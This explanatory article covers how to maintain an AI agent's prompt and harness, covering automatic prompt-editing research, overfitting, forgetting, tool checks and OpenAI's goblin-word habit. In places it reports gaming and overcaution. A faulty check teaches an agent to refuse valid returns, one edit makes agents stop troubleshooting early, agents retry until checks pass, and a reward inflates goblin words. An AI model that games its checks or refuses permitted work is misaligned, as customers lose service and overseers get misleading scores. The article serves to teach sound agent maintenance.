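An owner who knows why an instruction exists can test it cheaply by removing it and replaying the one task that prompted it, instead of checking the agent's whole range of work. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, the 29 clean runs needed to conclude that a task fails less than 10% of the time would cost about $3.40.

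The best time to test whether old instructions are still needed is when the supplier replaces the model, since the new one may no longer make the same mistakes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model each instruction was written for and setting a date to retest it. Instructions that guard against rare but serious damage are an exception, because even 29 clean runs are little evidence against a failure that happens once in 10,000. Chakrabarti advises keeping safety instructions out of any automatic pruning and having a person approve the other deletions.

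The owner's note on the kettle instruction could give the date of the refusal and the model version, and record that five replays without the instruction failed. He should keep the note where he will see it when he edits the prompt but the agent won't read it. A new model would probably still need this instruction, because how the shop counts its 30 days is a fact the model has to be given. An instruction to "think carefully about dates" adds no such fact, so a better model might well make it unnecessary.

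## Automatic systems that learn instructions from failures

The shop owner could let software add and prune instructions for him. Researchers have built systems that edit an agent's prompt as it works, without anyone approving each change. Most of them repeat the same steps. The agent attempts a task, and a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes an explanation of what went well or badly. That model, or another one, turns the explanation into an edit, and the agent uses the edited prompt from then on. The agent's underlying model doesn't change.

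The complaint in the kettle case could have arisen because the agent counted from the wrong date or because it was too strict. Such a system might therefore add an instruction to count from delivery, or one to be generous with unhappy customers.

Automatic editing also removes the effort that limits how often a person patches a prompt. Suppose the shop's agent handles 50 requests a week and fails 5% of them by chance. A system that edits after every failure would make about 130 edits a year, even though the agent has no fault to fix.

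### One failure at a time or many together

Some systems edit the instructions after every task, while others collect a batch of tasks first. Suppose the shop's agent mishandles every order that arrived in two parcels, and one request in ten concerns such an order. It also fails 5% of the other requests by chance. A batch of 60 requests would contain about nine failures, six of them from split orders. A person or a model reading the batch can see what those six have in common and check that the agent handled no split order correctly. A system that reads one failure at a time can find a plausible explanation for each of the nine, but has no evidence of which explanations matter.

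The drawback of waiting is that the agent keeps making the mistake until the batch is full. A system that edits after every task could fix the problem after the first split order and spare the other five customers.

Systems also differ in whether they test an edit before keeping it. Of the two best-known systems, ACE edits after every task and doesn't test its edits, while GEPA edits after a small batch of tasks and keeps an edit only if the score rises.

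### Early gains from ACE

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) introduced ACE, in which one model plays three roles. The Generator attempts the task, the Reflector reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons from successes and mistakes, and the Curator writes these lessons up as short, separate entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to a list called the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has counters for how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful.

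The entries are separate because of a failure in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrote all of its notes at every step. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

The main test of ACE used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday applications such as email. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, and the scores are averages of four measures of success:

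| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4 |
| GEPA, learning from training tasks | 46.4 |
| ACE, learning from training tasks with correct answers | 59.4 |
| ACE, learning from training tasks without correct answers | 57.2 |
| ACE, learning only during the test | 56.1 |
| ACE, learning from training tasks and then during the test | 59.5 |

When ACE learned during the test, the agent attempted each task before the system learned from it, so the gains did not come from repeating tasks it had already seen.

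These results suggest that editing after every result is not always tampering. ACE edits its playbook after every result, without any testing, and gained 14 to 17 points. This is probably because much of the playbook consists of reusable code and facts about the applications. A marble's miss contains no information about the next roll, but if an error message explains which date format an application requires, that format will still be correct in the next task.

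Without such feedback, ACE is less dependable. In the FiNER test, a model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 types, and a wrong label doesn't cause a program to fail. Learning during the test raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when the Reflector was given the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it wasn't. On a second financial test, which involved calculations, accuracy rose by 11 points even without the answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that ACE outperformed the unadapted model unless every update was deliberately harmful.

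### GEPA's small batches and validation set

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, described a more cautious loop:

1. Choose a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the original, and run it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. Have a model read the records, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and rewrite the prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it unless the score rises.
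4. Score each surviving prompt on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

In step 1, GEPA picks a prompt at random from those that lead on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on many. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 48.8 to 61.3. Always editing the prompt with the best average raised it only to 54.9, because the search soon got stuck on one idea.

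GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score across six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9, and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0 to 65.2, on questions not used in the search. The two models gained 20 and 31 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, but only 2 and 5 points on IFBench, which tests instruction following.

GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per benchmark, mostly to score prompts on the validation set rather than to find things to change. An owner who patches by hand usually puts most of the effort into wording the change, then tests it with one quick retry.

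In the AppWorld comparison, though, GEPA gained only 4 points and used four times as many runs as ACE. The two systems differ in too many ways for this to settle whether batches are better, and Zhang and colleagues were testing their own system. All these results come from models that are now old. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that a later system, which also rewrites its own procedure for building prompts, reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer runs. But training accuracy is a poor guide to how an agent will handle new tasks.

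### ACE on more varied tasks

AppWorld suits ACE because the same applications recur. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), Yusen Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, examined how much the gains depend on this. In the thesis, the agent attempts each task only once, much as a shop's agent has to get a refund right the first time.

Hu first tried to improve ACE on AppWorld by giving the part that edits the prompt a lasting memory. One of the two versions had also practised by retrying tasks beforehand, but neither reliably did better than the corresponding ACE-style system without the memory. In a test with a smaller model, the version with memory built a much larger playbook and performed worse. Uncontrolled growth may have hurt performance, as people often fear with hand-written instruction files, but worse entries could also explain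 the result.

Hu then ran ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark whose tasks have less in common, and found no consistent gain over agents that didn't adapt. The lack of recurring tasks and the difficulty of the tasks are both possible reasons, and the experiment can't separate them.

Hu built an automated audit that compared the benchmark's internal files with records of what agents had done on 74 tasks they often failed. All 74 tasks had problems in the benchmark itself, and 35 also had problems in the agent's work. For the other 39, the audit found no well-supported agent mistake to learn from.

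A faulty check can teach an agent to do the wrong thing. Suppose the shop tests its agent with a program that still uses an old 14-day return policy. The agent correctly grants a refund on day 20, and the program marks this as a failure. A model that looks for a mistake in the record may well identify the refund, and the system adds an instruction to refuse returns after 14 days. The agent then passes the test but wrongly refuses real customers' returns. Replaying the task would not expose the error, because the faulty check fails the correct answer every time.

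Hu points out that the 74 tasks can't be used to estimate how much of Toolathlon is faulty, because the sample consists of frequent failures. A system that learns from failures has a similarly skewed sample, so a few faulty benchmark tasks can supply a large share of what it learns. In the earlier replay example, five faulty tasks in 100 caused about half of the failures.

### Misread failures

Even when the task is sound, the explanation of the failure may be wrong. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems that learned only from failed attempts. One stored lessons as memories, one edited a document of skills, and one edited guidance in the harness. The researchers gave each agent tasks it had already failed three times in a row, and did not tell the systems that the attempts they were learning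 from had failed.

After an edit, the agents could solve some of the tasks that had prompted it. But they rarely improved on new tasks, and some got worse. Extending the process to 800 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, didn't change this.

The researchers then read the edits and found that, depending on the model and benchmark, between a quarter and just over half missed the real cause of the failure or gave a wrong one. Other edits turned a sound observation into a bad rule. For example, "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". One edit added advice to stop troubleshooting and pass the customer on after three failed explanations, even when the agent still had repairs to try.

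These error rates partly reflect the harsh conditions. A system that isn't told an attempt failed can easily treat a bad step as a good one. Results on new tasks improved slightly when the systems were told the outcome.

When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons they had checked by hand, the agents solved somewhat more of the original tasks in all five set-ups, but in four of them the final score on new tasks was no better than with no lessons. The lessons were correct but tied to the details of one task, such as an instruction about kettles ordered 33 days ago.

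Learning from successful attempts helped much more on new tasks. A failed attempt can show that a step was wrong, while a successful one shows a whole sequence of steps that works. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, because the successful attempts came from tasks the agent had already solved three times in a row. Still, the result may help explain why ACE, which learns from successes as well as mistakes, did better than these systems.

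### Gains that come from trying again

An automatic editor may seem to improve an agent simply because the agent gets more attempts. Wang and colleagues checked for this in their study of harness evolution, which found no average gain on 34 held-out tasks. They compared editing with plain repetition on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three models and giving each method a budget of five attempts per task. The editing system could change the agent's prompt, tools and other parts of the harness between rounds.

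| Method | Tasks solved without test results | Tasks solved with test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Best of five attempts, original harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt, edited harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Any of five attempts, one per version of the harness | not measured | 79.0% |

In the first column, the agent had to judge for itself which of its five attempts was best, and the editor did not know which attempts had succeeded. Under those conditions, editing lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. In the second column, a program checked the answers. The five versions of the harness together solved 79.0% of the tasks, well above 67.6% but below the 82.0% solved in five attempts with the original harness.

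Wang and colleagues take the lack of a gain on held-out tasks as a sign of severe overfitting, meaning that the edits suited only the tasks used to write them. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the edits barely helped even on those tasks. A single attempt at them with the edited harness scored only 2.1 points higher than one with the original.

The logs in *VERSE* show how little a typical edit achieves. In 18 runs, an automatic editor predicted which failed tasks each edit would fix, but only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next run. In the simulated telephone company described earlier, 12% of failed tasks passed when rerun with no change. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but luck could account for many of the apparent repairs. On separate validation tasks, the edits fixed 148 and broke 134.

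Editing worked much better in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. Wang and colleagues let an agent rewrite its own notes, skills and tools during a game, and compared it with an agent that kept revising its play with a fixed harness. The score, which rewards finishing levels in few moves, rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Editing only the notes accounted for about half of the gain with Opus and less than a third with GPT. The rest came from letting the agent write skills and tools, such as one that compares successive pictures of the game.

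These edits didn't have to work on any other task. A game's rules stay the same from one move to the next, and the agent sees the effect of every action, so a correct lesson is useful within minutes. An agent that handles many kinds of work needs edits that transfer. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that encourages this by drawing every training batch from five benchmarks in different fields, so an edit has to work for several kinds of task at once.

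### Edits that break earlier abilities

Text that seems irrelevant to a task can still make an agent much worse at it. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt contained trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut GPT-5 Mini's success on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. This failure would be hard to predict from reading the prompt, though a search for the most harmful text doesn't show how often ordinary additions cause such failures.

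Ordinary edits can do as much damage when the kind of task changes. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, let two automatic systems edit a coding agent's harness for one kind of task and then for another. On 50 bug-repair tasks, one of the systems raised the agent's score from 82% to 94%. After five more rounds of edits, this time for tasks that involved adding new features, the score on the same repair tasks fell to 32%. When the second kind of task was writing tests, both systems left the agent able to repair almost no bugs.

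Editing for test-writing produced a prompt with an instruction to write a test and then undo any changes to the program. On a repair task, an agent following that instruction would undo its own repair. Of the repair, test-writing and feature tasks that went from passing to failing, 87% involved checks or requirements that suited only the newer kind of task. Applying each check only to the kind of task it was written for might avoid much of this damage.

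Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call such losses "harness-level forgetting" and propose a check with three conditions. An edit must improve the score on the current task by a set amount. It must produce valid output, for example by using tools correctly. It may break no more than a fixed number of tasks in a sample of earlier tasks that the agent now solves. The system that writes the edits has no access to this sample, so it can't tailor the edits to those tasks.

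Two versions of the check were tested on six kinds of household task in ALFWorld, with the small model Qwen3.5-9B. The strict version allowed no losses in the sample of earlier tasks, and the lenient one allowed any number. Forgetting here means the average drop from the best score on each kind of task to the final score.

| | Unchanged harness | Strict version | Lenient version |
|---|---|---|---|
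| Average over the six kinds of task | 47.1% | 61.7% | 63.0% |
| Tasks solved, out of 134 | 61 | 81 | 81 |
| Forgetting | none | 2.6 points | 10.9 points |

The task counts follow from the published percentages. The lenient version has the higher average only because the six task types have different numbers of tasks. It solved all 17 two-object tasks, against 13 for the strict version, but did worse at cleaning and cooling objects. The strict check therefore reduced forgetting without lowering the total number of tasks solved. MemRL, a rival system based on memory, also achieved this, solving 80 tasks with 1.8 points of forgetting.

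A strict check has two weaknesses when an agent's results vary. Suppose the sample has 20 earlier tasks and the system runs each one once per version. An edit that breaks 5% of all earlier tasks outright has a 36% chance of breaking none of the 20 and passing the check. If the agent succeeds at each task 95% of the time, an edit that changes nothing has a 62% chance of appearing to break at least one of the 20 and being rejected. Rerunning the apparent losses would prevent many harmless edits from being rejected, but catching more of the harmful ones takes a larger sample.

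### When automatic editing is learning

An automatic edit is more like learning than tampering if the agent will meet the same situation again, the edit addresses the real cause of the failure, and a test confirms the improvement before the edit stays. Strength in one of these conditions can partly make up for weakness in another. ACE worked on AppWorld without such a test because the applications kept recurring and the error messages were informative. GEPA can work despite many wrong diagnoses because it discards most of the resulting prompts.

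However, a test can't make up for a lack of useful lessons. Of the three systems that learned only from failures, the one that tried its edits on a validation set had the steadiest scores on new tasks but still gained little. A test also can't help if it contains the same error as the feedback, like the program with the 14-day policy.

The shop gets the same kinds of refund requests repeatedly, which favours automatic editing. Complaints are an unreliable way to identify the agent's mistakes, because customers also complain about correct refusals. The owner could let a system propose edits from a monthly batch of requests that includes some the agent handled well. A person could check the supposed mistakes against the returns policy, and the owner could test each edit on new requests.

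Even a good test can let more useless edits through when there are more proposals. With PACE's 5% limit, six or seven of 130 useless edits a year could get through, compared with less than one if each monthly batch led to one proposal.

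## Fixing the system instead of adding an instruction

An owner who reads a month's failures together may find that the best response is to change the agent's harness rather than add an instruction. This corresponds to Deming's remedy for the funnel, which was to improve the apparatus. Besides rewording the prompt, the owner can change the agent's tools, the information it receives with each task, the range of tasks it handles, and the automatic checks on its work.

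### Sorting failures by type

Suppose the shop's agent mishandles 60 of 1,200 requests over three months. The owner describes each failure in one line and sorts the descriptions into groups:

| Type of failure | Number | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong return deadline | 22 | Make the order tool return the deadline |
| Out-of-date sale terms | 13 | Add the current terms to conversations about sale items |
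| Repair claim treated as a return | 9 | Send repair claims to staff |
| Refund larger than the price paid | 4 | Make the payment tool reject the amount |
| No common pattern | 12 | None |

If all four changes worked perfectly, the failure rate would fall from 5% to 1%. An owner who responded to each failure on the day it happened could have added 60 instructions, 12 of them for failures that have nothing in common.

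The kettle refund belongs to the largest group. The order tool currently returns an order date and a delivery date, and the agent counts the days. A programmer could make the tool return the last day the shop accepts each parcel back, or a note that the parcel hasn't arrived. The agent would then have nothing to count, and it would get a clear answer for split and undelivered orders, which the instruction about delivery dates didn't resolve. This takes longer than editing a prompt, and a bug in the calculation would affect every customer. But ordinary code gives the same result each time, so a few test orders would reveal most bugs.

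Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a similar repair to a coding agent. After the agent moved out of the project's main folder, it made mistakes with relative file paths. Anthropic changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. The guide calls this poka-yoke, a Japanese manufacturing term for designing a job to be hard to do wrong. Anthropic spent more time on this agent's tools than on its overall prompt.

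The remedy for the out-of-date sale terms is to supply the right text when the agent needs it. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* explains how to do a version of this with a coding agent, by attaching an instruction to certain files so that the agent reads it only when it works with one of them. The instruction then can't affect unrelated tasks.

Sending repair claims to staff narrows the agent's job. It also makes the agent's success rate look better, because some of the hardest requests no longer count. The owner should compare results from before and after the change using only the kinds of request the agent still handles.

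### The case for fixing every mistake at once

Some experienced users of coding agents would object to waiting three months. Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, fixes each mistake when he sees it. *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026) calls this "harness engineering", which means engineering a solution so that the agent never makes that mistake again. For simple mistakes, such as repeatedly running the wrong command, he adds a line to AGENTS.md. For others, he writes programs, such as scripts that take screenshots or run a selected set of tests. He says that every line in Ghostty's instruction file responds to a bad behaviour, and that the file almost completely resolved all of these behaviours.

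Anthropic's advice on editing CLAUDE.md varies. An Anthropic online course describes it as a file that a team revises after every mistake. The reference documentation suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review catches something Claude should have known about the project. A best-practices guide tells users to cut any line whose removal wouldn't cause mistakes, and to check whether an edit changes Claude's behaviour.

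There are good reasons to act quickly. An agent that keeps running the wrong command probably lacks a fact about the project, and one line can supply it. Someone who works beside an agent all day also sees its successes, unlike the shop owner, who reads only complaints. If the fix waits until the end of the month, the mistake may happen again in the meantime, and people may have forgotten the details. A program that makes the error impossible works whether or not the original failure was due to chance.

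There is less evidence that such fixes work. Hashimoto doesn't report how often the mistakes would have recurred without his lines, and a mistake that happened by chance would usually not have recurred for a while anyway. In the six-week failure record described earlier, which came from a similar policy, most failures with a known outcome recurred. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a bug that occurred five times even though Claude saved a note after each failure.

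Waiting for a second occurrence helps less than one might expect, because chance mistakes also recur. Suppose the shop's agent makes a particular mistake by chance in 1% of requests and handles 50 requests a week. The second instance will arrive after four weeks on average. The owner could find out sooner whether the mistake is persistent by replaying the request a few times after the first failure.

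### What a sentence changes and what a check changes

An immediate fix doesn't conflict with Deming's advice if it changes only the behavior that failed. For example, a check in the payment tool can stop any refund larger than the price paid. It leaves all other refunds alone, so adding it after a single failure isn't tampering, even if the failure was a freak accident. Similarly, putting a rim around the table stops marbles from falling off without moving the funnel.

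The sentence "be careful with refund amounts" goes into every conversation and may make the agent hesitate over refunds it used to get right. If the error occurs in 1% of requests, a sentence that eliminates it does net harm if it lowers the success rate on the other 99% by more than about one percentage point.

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the intended effect and the side effect of real edits to Skills, the instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They took 300 added instructions from the edit histories. Each instruction named something concrete, such as a command or a file, and a language model wrote a request that needed the instruction but didn't mention it. Sixteen models did what the instruction required 25% of the time with the old version of the Skill and 66% of the time with the new one.

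The gain came mainly from new information. When the old version had never mentioned the command or file, compliance started at about 5% and rose by 51 to 66 points, depending on the model. When the old version already mentioned it, compliance started at 61% and rose by only 8 points. The higher starting point left less room to improve, but 18 of a sample of 30 such edits also just restated an existing instruction. An owner who responds to a repeated mistake by restating the same instruction more sternly should therefore expect little improvement.

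The new instructions also had a small but measurable effect on requests that didn't need them. On 260 such requests, six models used the instruction's command or file 2 to 6 percentage points more often than before, compared with 38 to 45 points more often on requests that did need it. An unnecessary mention may be harmless.

An instruction also doesn't guarantee the right action. When agents could run commands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action on 62% of 80 tasks with the old Skill and 81% with the new one. Claude Code's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as context rather than enforced configuration. Anthropic recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides. A hook is a script that runs automatically at a fixed point, such as just before the agent uses a tool.

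Checks bring false alarms instead. Let q be the share of actions that are wrong, f the share of correct actions that the check blocks, C the cost of an error and c the cost of a false alarm. A check that catches every error is worth having if

q·C > (1 − q)·f·c

Suppose one refund in 300 is too large and costs the shop $60. Suppose also that the check wrongly blocks 1% of correct refunds, for instance when a customer is owed postage as well, and that each false alarm costs $3 in staff time. In 300 refunds, the check prevents one $60 error and raises about three false alarms, which cost $9. It would stop saving money only if it blocked nearly 7% of correct refunds.

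The calculation assumes that staff examine every blocked refund properly, but three in four alarms in this example are false, and people who see mostly false alarms stop reading them. Anthropic warns that by the tenth approval request, users are just clicking through.

Deming told managers to stop depending on inspection for quality, because it finds defects only after the process has produced them. The payment check keeps the money from leaving, but the agent has still made the mistake. The owner should count how often the check fires. If it stops several refunds a week, there is a common cause to find, just as the General Electric staff found a faulty valve behind disturbances that their adjustments had partly hidden.

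### Turning written instructions into checks

Few software projects use hooks. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) examined 2,853 public projects that configure a coding agent. Instruction files were by far the most common way to configure the agent, and often the only one. Hooks appeared in no more than 20% of the projects for any of the four main tools. The count leaves out ordinary tests and style checkers, which many projects have.

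*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that automatically writes checks from an instruction file. One language model rewrites each instruction as a precise requirement, and another turns most of these into short programs. The programs intercept commands, search the code for forbidden patterns, or examine dependencies between parts of the project. For example, the instruction file for the VS Code editor forbids the command "npm run compile". When an agent tries to run it, a check blocks it and returns the instruction and the approved alternative. Requirements that need judgement go to a language model, which can only issue warnings.

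Sharma tested this on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. The projects had no instruction files, so a model wrote them from existing documentation and settings. The same agent worked with the file alone, with a language model reviewing its work against the file, or with the automatic checks. In the last two conditions, it had up to five rounds to correct itself.

| Method | Work with no violations | Tasks solved | Average time per task |
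|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| File and model reviewer | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| File and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

The rise in compliance partly reflects how Sharma measured it. The same checks guided the agent and judged its final work, so an agent with access to them could keep correcting its work until it passed. The checks are also sometimes wrong. When Sharma ran them on the projects' existing code, people examined 384 of the reported violations and agreed with 82.8%. Some of the measured compliance may therefore come from satisfying mistaken checks.

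The share of tasks solved is better evidence, because the benchmark's own tests determined whether each task was solved. With the checks, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed with the file alone, and failed nine that it had solved with the file alone. If the checks made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3% of the time. The agent with a model reviewer also had extra rounds of correction but solved no more tasks than the agent with neither the reviewer nor the checks, so the extra rounds don't explain the gain.

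ContextCov deliberately interprets vague instructions strictly. For example, it turns "Use pnpm" (a package installer) into a check that blocks three rival installers throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a developer can correct a false alarm, whereas a missed violation goes unnoticed. That is reasonable when someone is available to correct it, but an agent working alone overnight may spend its remaining rounds on a problem that doesn't exist. About 10% of the runs with checks used all five rounds. In Pylint, the project with the most checks, the agent solved none of six tasks, compared with three when it had only the file. Six tasks are too few to show that the checks were responsible, but the result is a reason to watch for false alarms.

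Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work, and the model reviewer's poor results fit that warning. An agent that acts on every comment is adjusting after each result within a single task. Anthropic advises telling the reviewer to report only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

### Which parts of the harness help

A check is only one of the parts an owner could change. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, let an automatic system edit every part of a coding agent's harness over ten rounds. The agent started with a single tool for running commands and attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The researchers then put each kind of edit into the original harness by itself:

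| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| New memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| New tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| New middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| New standing prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All of them | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools, forced a final check before the agent could finish. The new tool displayed hints from files near each command, and the new standing prompt contained 79 lines of general working discipline.

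Lin and colleagues conclude that the gains came from memory, tools and middleware rather than the prompt. But the memory was also text, so the experiment doesn't show that code beats text. The memory held 12 lessons about particular situations, such as how to lay out a software package. These specific lessons did better than general advice, which agrees with the evidence from Skills.

The differences are also small. The loss from the prompt was two tasks and the gain from the memory was five, so chance could explain some or all of these differences. The 77.0% is the best of ten rounds on the tasks the system was learning from, so it probably overstates the improvement. On 500 tasks from another benchmark, the edited harness solved 75.6% and the original 75.2%, with the edited harness using 12% less text. With five other model settings on the original 89 tasks, the edited harness gained between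 2.3 and 10.1 points.

Changes that help on their own can interfere with each other. The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but all the edits together gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks, memory alone did better than the full set. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts pushed the agent to verify its work, and the repeated checking used up its limited steps. A guard in the new tool also made the agent stop too early on some hard tasks. Adding a check after every failure could therefore create the same kind of clutter as adding a sentence to the prompt.

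The system also had to predict which tasks each edit would fix and which it would break. About 34% of the predicted fixes happened, roughly five times the rate expected from random guessing, but the system predicted only 11% of the breakages. So changes to tools and checks need the same tests as a prompt patch, including tests on tasks the agent already handles.

Their value also depends on the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared a minimal harness, which gives the model one command-line tool, with two full products. None of the three had the highest pass rate on every model.

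### OpenAI's goblins

Sometimes the cause is in the model itself, where the agent's owner can't fix it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, mostly in odd metaphors. A single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, and the increase didn't alarm anyone at first. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for what the goblin answers had in common.

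"Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response. The personality's prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference.

The rest came from training. OpenAI had used a reward, an automatic score that training teaches a model to increase, to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also increased without that personality, at almost the same relative rate. Some of the model's answers then became training examples, which reinforced the habit.

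In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. The filtering needed care because mentions of raccoons and pigeons turned out to be part of the habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they immediately noticed the goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to talk about them. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction also forbids gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the instruction worked.

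The instruction treats a symptom, but it was a reasonable way to contain the problem. It responded to a persistent habit rather than one unlucky answer. Retraining GPT-5.5 to remove a verbal tic would have been far too expensive, and the instruction does little harm because few programmers need their coding agent to mention trolls. OpenAI had repaired the cause for later models, so the instruction should eventually become unnecessary. That is easy to test because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it.

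The same patch would have been a poor response in November 2025 if it had ended the investigation, because it would have hidden the goblins in one product while the reward kept producing them. The owner of a shop's agent can't repair a model's training, so he can only contain a habit like this and report it to the supplier. If the fault is in his own order system, he can repair it, and an instruction that works around the fault should stay only until somebody does.

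### A maintenance routine

Fixes in code become outdated, just as prompt instructions do. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to its harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, and the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to ask what they can stop doing.

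As the experiment with recorded reasons suggests, that is easier to answer when the owner knows why each fix is there. He can keep a short record for every instruction and check:

| Fix | Reason | Added for | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the 30 days from delivery | Agent refused a valid refund in five of five replays | Current model | When the order tool returns deadlines |
| Don't open with an apology | 40 of 100 replies did | Current model | At the next model change |
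| Block refunds above the price paid | Four overpayments in three months | Any model | Review false alarms every three months |
| Think carefully about dates | Unknown | Unknown | Now |

Each entry should also point to a saved request that the owner can replay. In Claude Code, the owner can keep the record in a comment beside the instruction. According to Anthropic, Claude Code removes HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, although the agent can still see them if it opens the file. Claude Code also has a command that searches instruction files for contradictions, missing files and instructions written for older models. It proposes edits and makes them only if the user approves. Its findings are good candidates to test first.

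Retests are due when the supplier changes the model, when a tool or policy behind the instruction changes, and otherwise on the recorded date. The owner then follows a few steps:

1. Remove one instruction in a test copy and replay its saved request, using the number of runs that the old failure rate calls for.
2. If the failure returns, put the instruction back, or replace it with a change to a tool or a check if that has become practical.
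3. If the failure stays away, run some similar requests before deleting the instruction from the live prompt.
4. Record the result and the model version, and set a new date for whatever remains.

At the cost of the replays described earlier, retesting thirty instructions with 29 runs each would come to about $100.

Similar requests matter because an instruction that looks redundant may still have an effect. Wang and colleagues examined deletions from real Skills and found that removing a duplicate instruction lowered compliance by 12 points on average, though they had only 27 such cases.

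The owner can check whether a safeguard against rare and serious damage still works by attempting the forbidden action himself in a test copy. He can remove the safeguard once the danger is gone, for example because the agent no longer has access to the payment tool.

Once the order tool returns the deadline for each parcel, the owner can replay the kettle request without the instruction about delivery dates. The agent used to fail this request every time, so five correct runs are good evidence that the change to the tool prevents the failure. If the agent also handles the split and undelivered orders correctly, the owner can delete the instruction.
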